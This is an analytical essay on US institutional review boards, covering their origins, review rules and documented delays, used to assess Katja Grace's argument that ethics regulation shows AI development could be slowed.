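# Institutional review boards as evidence that ethics rules can slow research, and their use in arguments about AI

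## What review boards are, and what Katja Grace infers from them

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) must approve much research on human beings before it begins. Critics argue that the boards delay or stop harmless and valuable studies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace counted research on humans among the valuable pursuits that concern about safety or ethics has held back, and cited such cases as evidence that slowing AI development would not be unprecedented.

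Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She wrote for people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone but dismiss the idea of slowing it down. Most people who complain about ethics review want less of it. Grace makes the same complaint but draws a conclusion from it about how much rules can slow research. That conclusion depends on what the boards do and where their power comes from.

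### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began to record the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. The study included 600 men, 399 of whom had syphilis, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Researchers told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood," a local name for several ailments, and did not obtain their informed consent. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men.

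The study continued until 1972, when Jean Heller of the Associated Press reported what a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, had disclosed. A government panel judged the study "ethically unjustified," and officials ended it that autumn. Congressional hearings the next year revealed other abuses, and support grew for a law that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, describes as a direct response to Tuskegee.

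That law was the National Research Act, *Public Law 93-348* (1974). Congress created a national commission of eleven members, only five of them researchers with experience of human subjects, to identify the ethical principles that should govern such research. It also ordered the health department to require a review board at every institution that applied for a grant or contract under the Public Health Service Act to study human subjects, so the boards entered federal law as a condition of federal funding. For research outside the department's authority, Congress asked only for an inquiry into whether some protection was needed. According to CDC's *Effects on Research*, from 1974 studies that the department conducted or funded also needed the voluntary informed consent of everyone who took part.

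The commission published its principles on April 18, 1979, in the Belmont Report, named after the conference center where the members had met in 1976. The text, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*, bases research ethics on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding harm and securing as much benefit as possible, and justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commissioners noted that banning riskier studies with no direct benefit to the children in them would rule out much research that promised to help children later. But they also said that an activity should undergo review if it contains any element of research. Trying something new on a patient counts as research if the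 doctor sets out to learn from the results whether it works in general, and as medical practice if the doctor is only trying to help that patient.

In 1991, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that the rule stayed virtually unchanged until the agencies issued a major revision in 2017, and that most of the new requirements became binding in January 2019. HHS said the revision was meant to reduce the burden on investigators as well as to protect subjects better. Each agency has to adopt the rule itself, and some have done so late. AmeriCorps (2024), the national service agency, added it to its regulations 33 years after the original version.

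### How a review proceeds

A researcher first has to determine whether a planned study counts as research on human subjects. The revised rule, which HHS reproduces in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), defines research as a systematic investigation that aims at "generalizable knowledge." A human subject is a living person from whom the investigator gathers information or biological samples by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. Communication counts as interaction, so a questionnaire is enough. The definition of research excludes journalism, biography and oral history when they concern the particular people they describe. The rule can therefore cover a sociologist who questions twenty nurses but not a reporter who asks them the same questions.

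People are often unsure where this line is. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rule within HHS, reviewed the emails it received between 2020 and 2024, and its *February/March Newsletter* (2026) lists "When is IRB approval required?" as a common question.

Much low-risk work is exempt from most of the rule. Surveys and interviews qualify if the records do not readily reveal who the subjects are, or if disclosing the answers could not reasonably expose them to legal trouble or damage their finances, careers or reputation. A survey that meets neither condition can still be exempt if a board checks its privacy safeguards in a "limited review". Short, harmless experiments on consenting adults qualify on similar terms. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions.

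The Common Rule itself imposes few requirements on a harmless questionnaire. But it does not specify who decides that a study is exempt, and many universities do not let researchers decide for themselves. Researchers may still have to submit an application for an exempt study and wait for the board's office to confirm that no review is necessary.

A study that is not exempt can get expedited review if it carries no more than minimal risk and fits a category on a list that HHS publishes. Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members, can then review the study without a meeting. They may approve it or require changes, but not reject it. The rule sets no deadline for any kind of review, including expedited review.

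Everything else goes to the full board. A board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are nonscientific and someone with no tie to the institution. To approve a study, a majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote for it.

A review board can approve a study only if it finds that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits for those subjects and the importance of the knowledge. It must also find that the choice of subjects is fair, that each subject or a legal representative will give informed consent (unless the board waives it), and that the plan protects privacy and monitors safety where appropriate. The board therefore weighs the value of the knowledge, but no criterion covers the harm of learning it a year later. The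 board also may not count the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as their influence on public policy, as a risk of the research.

A board can approve a study, reject it, or require changes before approving it. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond, but the investigator cannot appeal to a higher authority. Officials of the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not.

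The board continues to oversee a study after it starts. Investigators need its approval before making changes, except those needed to remove an immediate hazard to subjects, and it can suspend a study that departs from its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Studies reviewed by the full board generally need another review at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. The revision dropped this yearly review for most expedited studies. Since January 2020, it has also required institutions that collaborate on a federally supported study to rely on a single board for the American part of the work.

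### Why researchers comply

The federal government enforces the rule mainly through funding. An institution that wants federal money for nonexempt research on people must promise in writing to follow the rule, and must certify that a board has approved each study. Work may not start until the funding agency has that certification. The agency can also restrict the institution's written promise, and it may not fund such research there without one. A university that tolerates one careless project may thus put many others at risk, which gives administrators a reason to be stricter than the rule requires.

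The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own regulations on consent and review boards for clinical studies of the products it regulates, so a company that tests a new drug with its own money still needs a board. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress told HHS to harmonize the two sets of rules as far as possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA proposed changes in 2022 but never made them final. A federally funded drug trial may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

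Neither body of rules covers a privately funded survey of political opinions, for example. In 2011 the government proposed to close part of that gap by covering every study at an institution that receives federal funds, regardless of who paid for it, as *The Scientist* reported in *An Overhaul for Human Research*. The revised rule does not include this change, and OHRP is now rewriting the form on which institutions make their promise, partly to clarify which research the regulation covers.

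The review system grew from a federal mandate, but private rules now extend it to much of the research that the mandate doesn't cover. Medical journals commonly require authors to state that an ethics committee approved their study, so a researcher who skips review may have no good journal to publish in. Many universities require board review for all their research on people, whoever funds it. Some of the burden that critics blame on federal regulation therefore comes from choices made by universities and journals. This hardly weakens the example for Grace, who argues elsewhere in her essay that people can coordinate on restraint through stigma, imitation and scattered local rules, without any central agreement.

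### What Grace infers

Grace uses "slowing AI" to mean reducing the general pace of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She had met the assumption that any of this would be radical and unheard-of, since nobody can change the path technology follows. She first answers that most possible machines are never built because they are worthless, and that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless too. She then grants that the makers might disagree, or might gain a lot before the harm occurred, and asks whether strong economic incentives make a technology unavoidable.

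In reply she lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value and whose progress or uptake appears "drastically slower than it could be" because of concern about safety or ethics. The first is medical research, where her examples are the time covid vaccines spent in trials and an FDA ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which she says lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s despite 500,000 deaths a year. She also lists nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, weapons of mass destruction (unless, she adds, those are simply not useful), human cloning, genetic modification of humans and food, and the early gene-splicing experiments that biologists voluntarily suspended in the 1970s.

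Grace's ninth item is "Much of science about humans?", and the question mark is hers. In support, she describes the trouble ethics rules caused her in a recent survey. Her complaint covers both IRB matters and European data protection law, which are separate systems with separate purposes.

Grace uses the list to deny that economic incentives make every valuable technology inevitable. One sound counterexample would be enough. The genetic modification of humans is a stronger example than research on humans, much of which yields papers rather than products, so its rules may not face much commercial pressure. Grace observes that countries barely pursue genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. She adds that valuable technologies can also be delayed for more ordinary reasons. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold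 on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around that time. From this she guesses that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought."

She also concludes that slowing a technology out of caution, even "probably-excessive" caution, is commonplace. A list of favorable cases is weak support for a claim about frequency. Grace assembled hers from guesses, with some inspiration from a colleague's spreadsheet and the language model GPT-3, and she did not compare it with the technologies that went ahead at full speed despite ethical objections. Review boards are still among her better examples for this claim. They are a decades-old routine rather than a single dramatic ban, they cover a large part of a whole field of inquiry, and few people would call their existence extreme.

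If restraint is that ordinary, slowing AI would not be a radical step. Grace infers little more than this from the precedents. She writes that she could go either way on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses yes. Her main point is that people should think about it.

Grace's argument holds even if the rules are unwise, as long as they are effective. If a board delays a harmless questionnaire for no good reason, the regulation has failed, but for Grace the delay also shows that rules can impede work people want to do. She made the point more sharply in an interview the following year, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, where she said that the people who call AI progress impossible to stop are often similar to those who complain that the FDA blocks valuable things over minor concerns. Anyone who holds both views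 needs to explain why AI is different.

One of her interviewers then asked whether anyone had slowed a technology that was actually dangerous, rather than one that worried people. Grace offered the gene-splicing moratorium, but admitted that she did not know how dangerous those experiments had been. This is a weakness of arguing from excessive caution, because such cases can show that obstruction is possible but not that it slows the technologies that are dangerous.

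Grace answers in her essay that ignorant regulations do "just fine" at slowing a broad area of activity, because obstructing something takes less understanding than making it run well. That is plausible for the general pace of AI, but much less so for the rest of what she means by slowing it, which includes moving effort from dangerous work to safer work and halting only the dangerous kind. To do either, regulators have to be able to tell dangerous work from safer work, and a board that burdens harmless surveys is poor evidence that they can.

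Grace based the ninth item of her December 2022 essay on her own survey and on her doubt that other researchers were much better than she was at working out the rules. She did not take the example from the best-known critics of the boards. Simon Whitney's book-length attack on the system did not come out until 2023. She cites the blogger Scott Alexander for several objections to slowing AI, but not on research ethics.

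## First-hand accounts and documented cases

### Grace's survey

Grace's complaint arose from a survey in which she and a colleague asked machine learning researchers when they expected machines to outperform people and how good or bad the results would be. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading conferences, and 738 responded. The questions took about 15 minutes and posed very little risk to respondents.

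Grace wrote that European data rules and "IRB-related things" together "added maybe more than half of the effort of the project." If she meant more than half of the total, the rules at least doubled the work. If she meant more than half of what the survey would otherwise have needed, they raised the work by at least 50 percent. Either figure is a guess about effort, not calendar time. AI Impacts accepted responses from June 12 to August 3, 2022, and published its results the next day. Grace ran the survey again in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and in 2024, as she explains in her *FAQ* on its methods. The rules added work but did not stop the survey, and she does not say that they delayed it.

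It is unclear whether a review board ever saw the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' consent page for participants does not mention a board and lists Grace herself as the contact for questions about their rights. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the ethics committee of the University of Bonn approved the 2023 edition. Grace's "IRB-related things" may therefore refer to a review, or only to finding out whether she needed one.

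She probably did not need a full review under the Common Rule. AI Impacts mentions no federal funder, and the survey would very likely have been exempt even with a federal grant. The survey software recorded locations and IP addresses, so the answers may not have been anonymous to the researchers. That alone would not have ruled out an exemption, since disclosing someone's guess about when machines will replace surgeons would be unlikely to harm their career. If she had worked at a university, she might still have had to apply for the exemption.

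The European part of Grace's complaint concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to businesses as well as scientists and does not require an ethics committee to approve a study. She understood it to forbid collecting data in the EU without a promise to delete a person's data on request, wherever it might have gone. This overstates the rule, because Article 17(3)(d) lets researchers refuse a request if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

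The exception might not have helped much for a survey like hers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, reads it narrowly in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Researchers have a better case for refusing if they have few subjects and each one matters to the result. With a large sample, a few deletions may do no serious harm, and a handful of withdrawals would hardly have changed the median of several hundred forecasts. So Grace probably would have had to honor most requests while she could still tell whose answers were whose. The same duty would not apply to the public dataset, because the GDPR does not cover data that nobody can trace to a person.

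Grace admits that she may have misunderstood the rules. That would not matter much for her purposes, since a researcher who misreads a rule still spends the time. It would matter more in judging review boards, because she gives a single figure for two systems, and the boards could have taken a great deal of her time or almost none.

### Alexander's bipolar study

Scott Alexander's *My IRB Nightmare*, posted on Slate Star Codex in August 2017, describes his failed attempt to test a short screening questionnaire for bipolar disorder. In 2014 he was training as a psychiatrist at a hospital where colleagues used the questionnaire to diagnose the disorder. He thought it misled them, because patients who had merely been happy and then sad about a football game would answer yes.

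Alexander planned to give the questionnaire to new patients and compare their scores with the diagnoses that a senior colleague, "Dr. W," made after a full interview. He expected about 100 patients in three months. First he had to take several hours of ethics training, find a senior doctor to take formal responsibility, and fill in the short version of the application, which was 22 pages long.

In October 2014 the board objected to his consent form. It wanted the form to include the study's title, though the title would tell patients what the questionnaire was looking for. It also wanted a paragraph about risks, though other doctors in the hospital gave patients the same questionnaire without one. Finally, it wanted signatures in pen, but the ward did not let patients have pens in case they stabbed themselves, and the hospital refused to make an exception. After weeks of argument, Dr. W found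 a rule that allowed a simpler form for very safe studies, and the board gave preliminary permission.

Many patients were too ill or too hostile to take part, and by January 2015 Alexander had about 25 results. He was about to move to another clinic, so he recruited a junior doctor to continue the study. The board took two and a half months to approve her, and by then she had only two weeks left before she moved on too. That July the board decided that the simpler form did not cover access to the patients' diagnoses, which the investigators themselves had made. Alexander then spent a year in another town, while he and Dr. W each assumed that the other was looking after the study. When he returned, the study had 40 usable results, and over the next three months he and new recruits brought the total to 70.

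In November 2016 the national hospital system that owned the hospital audited all of its studies. The auditor found 27 infractions in Alexander's study, including the pencil signatures and a failure to define "violent" in a rule about when to stop questioning a patient. She called this a fairly good result and did not want to close the study, but she wanted 27 changes, each approved by the board. Alexander and Dr. W gave up and shredded the data.

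Alexander published this account eight months after the study ended and nearly three years after it began. The 27 changes are its best-supported part because he had the audit report in front of him, but he says he does not remember the dispute over diagnoses very well. He later retold the story on his blog Astral Codex Ten, writing that after a few months of slow progress, the board itself re-evaluated its projects and demanded the changes. In the earlier version, which is more detailed and was written closer to the events, the hospital system's auditor demanded them. That version also includes delays that no reviewer caused, chiefly the year when nobody was in charge.

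Readers sent Alexander accounts of similar experiences, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On My IRB Nightmare* on Slate Star Codex. A Canadian emergency doctor had helped a trainee file more than 300 pages of forms for a study that would only have observed patients' breathing during treatment. They abandoned it after two years. Other readers thought Alexander had made things hard for himself. One, who had run simple surveys of children's diets, said half an hour with a board officer would have cleared up much of the trouble. A biotech researcher had waited five months for approval at the University of California, Berkeley, but only five days when a startup used a private board, and concluded that most of Alexander's problems came from his institution rather than from regulation. Alexander conceded that some of his mockery was unfair and that one experience was not enough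 to condemn all boards, but he still held that review had expanded too far into low-risk research.

### Whitney's cases

Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, served on Stanford's review board for two years and thought he was doing good work. In 1999 he moved to Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, where he began to hear scientists complain about their boards. He came to believe that boards exaggerate the hazards of low-risk research and use consent forms to shield their institutions from lawsuits. His book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) mostly blames the pressure that board members face rather than the members themselves. Alexander retold its main cases, with several errors, in a long review on Astral Codex Ten.

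In 2001, a volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended research there. Trials for patients with life-threatening illnesses could continue, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*, but Hopkins still called the order "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous." In Whitney's view, this and other suspensions ended a golden age of sensible boards. Alexander wrongly dates the death to 1998 and writes that Gary Ellis shut down every study at Hopkins after members of Congress berated him. Ellis had led OHRP's predecessor, which OHRP had already replaced by the time the volunteer died.

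Ellis's office did act against other research centers, and Alexander says that the faults were often trivial. At Duke University, the board had not properly documented that enough members attended its meetings. At a university in Virginia, a man complained that researchers had invaded his privacy by asking a relative about the family's medical history. A suspension also stopped studies that nobody had complained about, so other universities hired administrators to prevent even small lapses. At Northwestern University, the board's staff grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007. Staff numbers do not measure delay. Northwestern may also have had more studies to review by then, but growth in research could hardly explain a more than twentyfold increase.

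Whitney's best-known case is a project in which Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins worked with Michigan hospitals to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters. Staff followed a short checklist of proven precautions, such as washing their hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse* reports that 108 intensive care units took part and that infections fell by 66 percent. Hopkins's board had decided that the project did not need full review.

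Pronovost and his colleagues published the results in December 2006, and a complaint followed, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. By March 2007, Hopkins was answering allegations that it had broken the federal rules, according to a July 19 letter from OHRP (2007). OHRP found violations in that letter and wrote again on November 6 (OHRP, 2007). The hospitals had to stop collecting data, and each had to seek approval from a review board, O'Reilly (2008) reported in a medical newspaper.

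After doctors protested, the office relented in February 2008. Drew (2008), in *OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections*, announced that hospitals could keep using the checklist without falling under the research rules. In a letter to the Michigan hospitals, OHRP (2008) said that the original study, whose data collection it had halted for lack of review, would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. The Hospitalist's *Boost QI Research* noted that officials had hardly changed their position on the rules. By that summer Pronovost was asking the office for guidance on his next plans, and it replied in *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (OHRP, 2008).

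Alexander's account makes the damage look worse than these records suggest. He says OHRP acted after reading an admiring article in *The New Yorker*, but that article, by the surgeon Atul Gawande, appeared in December 2007, after both of the office's letters. He puts the delay at six months, but about three passed between the November letter and the reversal. He writes that the study resumed and then showed how many lives the checklist saved, but the main results had been in print for almost a year when the data collection stopped, so the order cannot have delayed them. It interrupted the follow-up and showed other hospitals that measuring an improvement in care could get them into trouble.

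In the ventilator case, doctors disagreed about how much fluid to give patients on ventilators, and a network of researchers began a clinical trial to compare giving more with giving less. Alexander says they had enrolled 400 of the 1,000 patients they needed by mid-2002, when OHRP told them to stop because two doctors had criticized the design of the network's previous trial. A panel of experts praised the research, but OHRP would not let it restart until a second panel had backed the investigators, about a year after the halt.

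Alexander calls the network PETAL, which did not exist until 2014. The trial belonged to its predecessor, the ARDS (acute respiratory distress syndrome) Network. He also describes Jerry Menikoff as the OHRP director who refused to budge, but Menikoff did not take over until 2008. However, a researcher, Michael Matthay, has independently described a similar event. He told MDedge that OHRP had halted a study sponsored by the National Institutes of Health in 2003 because officials disliked its design, and that the stoppage delayed results that later had a significant effect on patient care. His description fits the fluids trial.

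Alexander also blames the delay for thousands of deaths. The trial's results, published in 2006, do not support a number that high. Patients who received less fluid spent less time on ventilators, but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. A year's delay probably meant extra days in intensive care for many patients, which is a real harm but a much smaller one.

Both stoppages followed intervention by federal officials, not by a review board, in research already under way. In the checklist case, the officials faulted Hopkins's board for asking too little. The cases are therefore better evidence about the federal office, and about why boards became cautious, than about how boards treat an ordinary application.

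Other stories do show boards obstructing research. In 2009 the microbiologist Rob Knight wanted to swab people's skin and mouths to see how bacteria move between them, which he compared to kissing someone's hand. His board wanted the consent form to warn of smallpox, which had been extinct outside laboratories since the 1970s, and Knight got approval only after months of argument. In Alexander's follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, which includes readers' responses to his review, a surgeon describes an approved study that required a three-millimeter-wide sliver of skin from the edge of an incision he was already making. The board required him to read a six-page consent form aloud to each patient. Three patients agreed to sign but refused to listen to the rest, and he quit after his first day.

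### Researchers and subjects with no complaint

The same follow-up quotes a medical researcher who submits a project to a board about once a month and has never had one refused or substantially changed. For small, harmless studies like Alexander's, this researcher asks the board to waive consent, and the board has always agreed. The researcher works at several leading institutions and suggests that their boards may be more efficient because so much research money depends on them. Whitney passed on a similar account from a friend who helps develop gene therapies. She finds that boards are not really a problem, since her organization has standard procedures that they accept. Whitney thinks the burden falls on scientists with little or no funding who try things that a board has not seen before.

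Some research subjects have used the boards to contest unfair treatment over paid surveys. Researchers often recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks. A researcher can reject a worker's answers without paying for them, and too many rejections shut the worker out of other jobs. Amazon does not settle these disputes, and the boards were the only authority these workers could appeal to. One former worker, who had no other income at the time, said that complaining to the researcher's review board often worked, and that sometimes it was enough to mention knowing how to complain. Another pointed out that the researcher at fault was often a student who had misunderstood the website.

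A slower board does not necessarily protect patients better. A clinical researcher described a liver study in which one hospital's board took six months longer than most other hospitals' boards to let the work begin. The doctor in charge there then left liver tests unread for months while patients continued to receive an experimental drug. When the hospital reported this, the board acknowledged the report and did nothing more.

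Most of these accounts come from people who chose to write to a blogger known for attacking the boards, and Whitney picked his cases to support an argument. They show that oversight can end a harmless study, for example because of a consent form that patients won't sit through, a new approval for every change of staff, or an order from Washington. They cannot show how often this happens. Whitney told Alexander's readers that no national database records how many proposals boards reject as unethical, and that he knew of no board that tries to keep count. He called the subject "a largely data-free zone." Even a complete count of rejections would leave out Alexander's study, which his board never rejected.

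## Measurements of delay, cost and lives lost

Boards keep no tally of what they reject, but the time they take is better documented, because researchers know when they applied and when they could begin. Measuring how much the boards slow research is still hard, because a study may be waiting for several things at once and two institutions may treat the same study differently.

### How long review takes

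*Chat-IRB* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found wide variation in how boards interpret the regulations and reason about ethics. One board may also call a study exempt while another sends a very similar one for full board review. An average review time would therefore be a poor guide to how long a particular researcher will wait, and a project that needs every hospital to take part from the start has to wait for the slowest approval.

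In the readers' responses on Astral Codex Ten, the clinical researcher who described the neglected liver tests also compared commercial boards with hospitals' own. Small clinics often hire a commercial board, while large academic hospitals usually insist on using their own. The researcher estimated that a trial takes about three months to start with a commercial board and six months or more with a hospital's board. These figures are one person's impressions and cover the whole start-up period, not only the review.

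Much of the difference comes from scheduling. A commercial board may meet every week, but a hospital board rarely meets more than once a month and may require the papers two weeks beforehand. A researcher who misses that deadline by a day will wait about six weeks for a discussion, however quickly the board then reviews the study. Commercial boards also have a reason to work fast, since a clinic can hire a different board if reviews take too long.

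At many academic hospitals, a study must pass other committees before the board will review it. There may be separate committees for scientific merit, safety and statistics, and each takes two to five weeks, plus the time to answer its comments. Three in a row would take six to fifteen weeks, or a quarter to more than half of a six-month start-up. A count of the board's own review time would leave out these weeks, and it would not show that the board then considers the same three subjects again.

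Researchers cause some of the delay. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that in their own experience, applications often lack key details or contradict themselves, and applicants can be slow to answer questions. The boards' offices have too few staff and write confusing requests for changes. They also lack a searchable record of past decisions, so a board may have to settle the same question again. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that language models with access to such records check applications before people judge them, but they call for pilot studies and report no measured savings.

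The delay counts for Grace's purposes, whoever is at fault. But commercial boards apply the same federal regulations as hospital boards. If commercial boards do halve the start-up time, much of the delay at academic hospitals comes from how those hospitals organize review, and the hospitals could remove it without a change in the law.

### The price in money and lives

In his Astral Codex Ten review of Whitney's book, Alexander puts the direct cost of running the boards at about $100 million a year, and the cost of the delays and paperwork they impose on studies at another $1.5 billion. He doesn't explain where either figure comes from. Even if both are right, the total of $1.6 billion is less than the $2.6 billion that Whitney, replying to Alexander's readers, gave as the cost of developing a single new drug. That is too little money to matter much, so if the boards slow research a great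 deal, they must do it mainly through lost time and abandoned studies.

Alexander estimates, with "low confidence," that delays related to the boards probably kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. Near the start of the same review, he writes that the tighter enforcement since the 1990s saves fewer than ten lives every ten years and leads to the loss of "tens of thousands more." If the second figure also covers ten years, it means a few thousand deaths a year, which is much lower than his other estimate.

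He offers three pieces of evidence for the higher range. Australian oncologists calculated that delays in ethics review of cancer trials caused 60 deaths a year in Australia. The heart attack trial ISIS-2 finished six months late, which led to 6,000 deaths. He also thinks that boards probably killed tens of thousands of people by blocking trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers to test covid vaccines.

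Only the Australian figure is an annual rate. The United States has about 13 times as many people as Australia, so the same rate would mean about 800 American deaths a year. Cancer causes roughly a fifth of American deaths. If delays were as harmful for every other disease, relative to the number of people it kills, the total would be about 4,000, well below the 10,000 at the bottom of Alexander's range. This crude estimate could be too low, because the United States runs a large share of the world's trials and a delay there may hold back treatment for more people than a delay in Australia. But the total would reach 10,000 only if American delays were much more harmful than Australian ones.

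The other two examples are single events, so an annual figure based on ISIS-2 depends on how often review delays a trial that important. Alexander's range would require between two and seventeen such cases every year, but few trials find a cheap treatment that prevents so many deaths from such a common disease.

### The ISIS-2 calculation

In the 1980s, ISIS-2 tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in patients having heart attacks in sixteen countries. Some doctors already gave the combination and others did not. Doctors needed permission to compare the two approaches in a trial, but not to follow either one.

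In Britain, regulators told doctors to ask for consent and let them judge how. In the United States, according to Alexander, Harvard's board required a four-page form that listed every possible risk, including that the aspirin might taste bad. Patients having heart attacks had to sign that they had read and understood the form, and most refused so that they could get treatment sooner. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients a hundred times more slowly than Britain, and Alexander says this delayed the trial by six months.

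The estimate of deaths comes from a simple formula:

lives lost = length of the delay × lives the treatment saves per year

A loss of 6,000 lives in half a year implies that the treatment would save 12,000 a year. In the trial, about 13.2 percent of patients who received neither drug died of heart or blood vessel disease within five weeks, compared with 8 percent of those who received both, so the combination prevented about 5.2 deaths per 100 patients. At that rate, to save 12,000 people a year, doctors would have had to give it to about 230,000 patients a year who would not otherwise have received it. That is possible in a country with several hundred thousand heart attacks a year, but only if a large share of patients reached a hospital in time and could safely take a drug that causes bleeding. Alexander does not say whether all 6,000 were Americans.

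The calculation also assumes that the consent form alone caused the six-month delay. American doctors may have been less willing than British doctors to assign treatments at random, in which case a shorter form would have helped less. If the form caused only half of the delay, the estimated toll falls to 3,000. But six months may be an underestimate. The United States had about four times Britain's population, so at the British recruitment rate it would have supplied about four times as many patients as Britain did, and the trial could have ended much sooner.

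Another assumption is that doctors would have adopted the treatment as soon as they saw the results. Slower adoption would spread the loss over several years without changing the total. If doctors take five years to change their habits, results that come six months late delay each stage of that change by six months. The number of patients who eventually get the drugs matters more. If it is half the number assumed, the toll is again 3,000.

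The weakest assumption is that doctors had no other way of learning the answer. In 1986, two years before the full results of ISIS-2 appeared, a large Italian trial, GISSI, reported that streptokinase alone reduced deaths by nearly a fifth. In ISIS-2, each drug contributed about half of the combined benefit. If doctors were already using streptokinase because of GISSI, only the benefit of aspirin depended on ISIS-2, which would also halve the estimate. Halving all three quantities reduces the estimate from 6,000 to 750.

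Even 750 deaths would be a terrible consequence of requiring a consent form, but a death toll is a poor measure of how much the rules slowed the research. ISIS-2 recruited patients for nearly three years, so a six-month delay lengthened it by about a fifth. The estimated death toll is large because heart attacks are common and the treatment worked. The same delay to a trial of a useless drug might have caused no deaths. Critics naturally choose trials that succeeded, and anyone who extrapolates from those will overstate the harm from delaying an average trial.

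### What happened when the rule changed

The revision of the Common Rule should offer a better test, because researchers could compare review before and after it. HHS (2011) gave notice in July 2011 that it was considering changes, including simpler review for studies at several sites, but it did not publish the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), until five and a half years later. Most of the changes became binding seven and a half years after the first notice, and the requirement that studies at several sites use a single board became binding a year after that.

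The revision reduced some of the burden but also lengthened some consent forms. The Congressional Research Service describes a new option called broad consent, under which people can agree once to future studies of their stored samples and records. Researchers who rely on it need only a limited review and don't have to find the same people again. But when researchers collect identifiable samples or information, the consent form must now say whether later studies might use them with the names removed. Where relevant, it must also mention possible commercial profit and whole genome sequencing.

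Alexander calls the new exemptions for simple questionnaires "genuinely helpful," though he thinks boards remain as fearful as before. Measuring the exemptions' effect would require comparing the change in waiting times for surveys after January 2019 with the change for studies whose review rules stayed the same. The effect of the single-board requirement is harder to measure because the requirement began on January 20, 2020, weeks before covid disrupted research everywhere. Fast approval of covid studies would not show whether the requirement reduced delays overall, since a board can speed up one study by making others wait.

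Single review may reduce delay less than its name suggests. The clinical researcher quoted above says that a hospital doctor who wants to use an outside board may first have to justify the choice to the hospital's own board, which can take a long time and end in refusal. The federal mandate removes that choice for the studies it covers, but the hospital's other committees remain, and their reviews can take up much of the start-up period.

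The government has been slow to carry out its own reforms. Some of the revision's provisions for reducing burden depend on a new form for institutions' written promises. OHRP was still preparing that form in early 2026, seven years after most of the revised rule became binding.

### The 2026 plan to loosen the rule

The health department's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the Common Rule among the regulations it may cut back. The department is "considering revising" the rule further to clarify terms, exempt more low-risk research and make trivial changes to a study easier to approve. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, a university association, listed the plan (RIN 0937-AA16) at the proposed rule stage in July.

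That stage can begin long before anyone sees a draft. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules for the White House before agencies publish them. The plan does not appear in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated September 8. Gill (2026) reported on September 20, in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, that the department was still working on the proposal. Gill, who writes a newsletter hostile to the administration, objects most to the department's plan to redefine "undue influence," meaning improper pressure or inducement to take part. Under the present rule, boards must watch for it in research on vulnerable subjects such as children and prisoners.

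According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, the department admits the risks that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. Blizovsky also notes that the department had not published the wording of the new exemptions by early October. Without it, nobody could tell which studies would escape review or who would decide.

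The plan is part of a wider effort to speed up American research. In June, HHS (2026) announced "Operation TrialBlazer," a department-wide campaign to strengthen the country's position in clinical trials. Some of its measures are still at the consultation stage. For example, the department's inspector general asked for comments on whether to relax anti-kickback rules for payments to trial participants, but the existing rules still apply (Ropes & Gray, *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access*, 2026).

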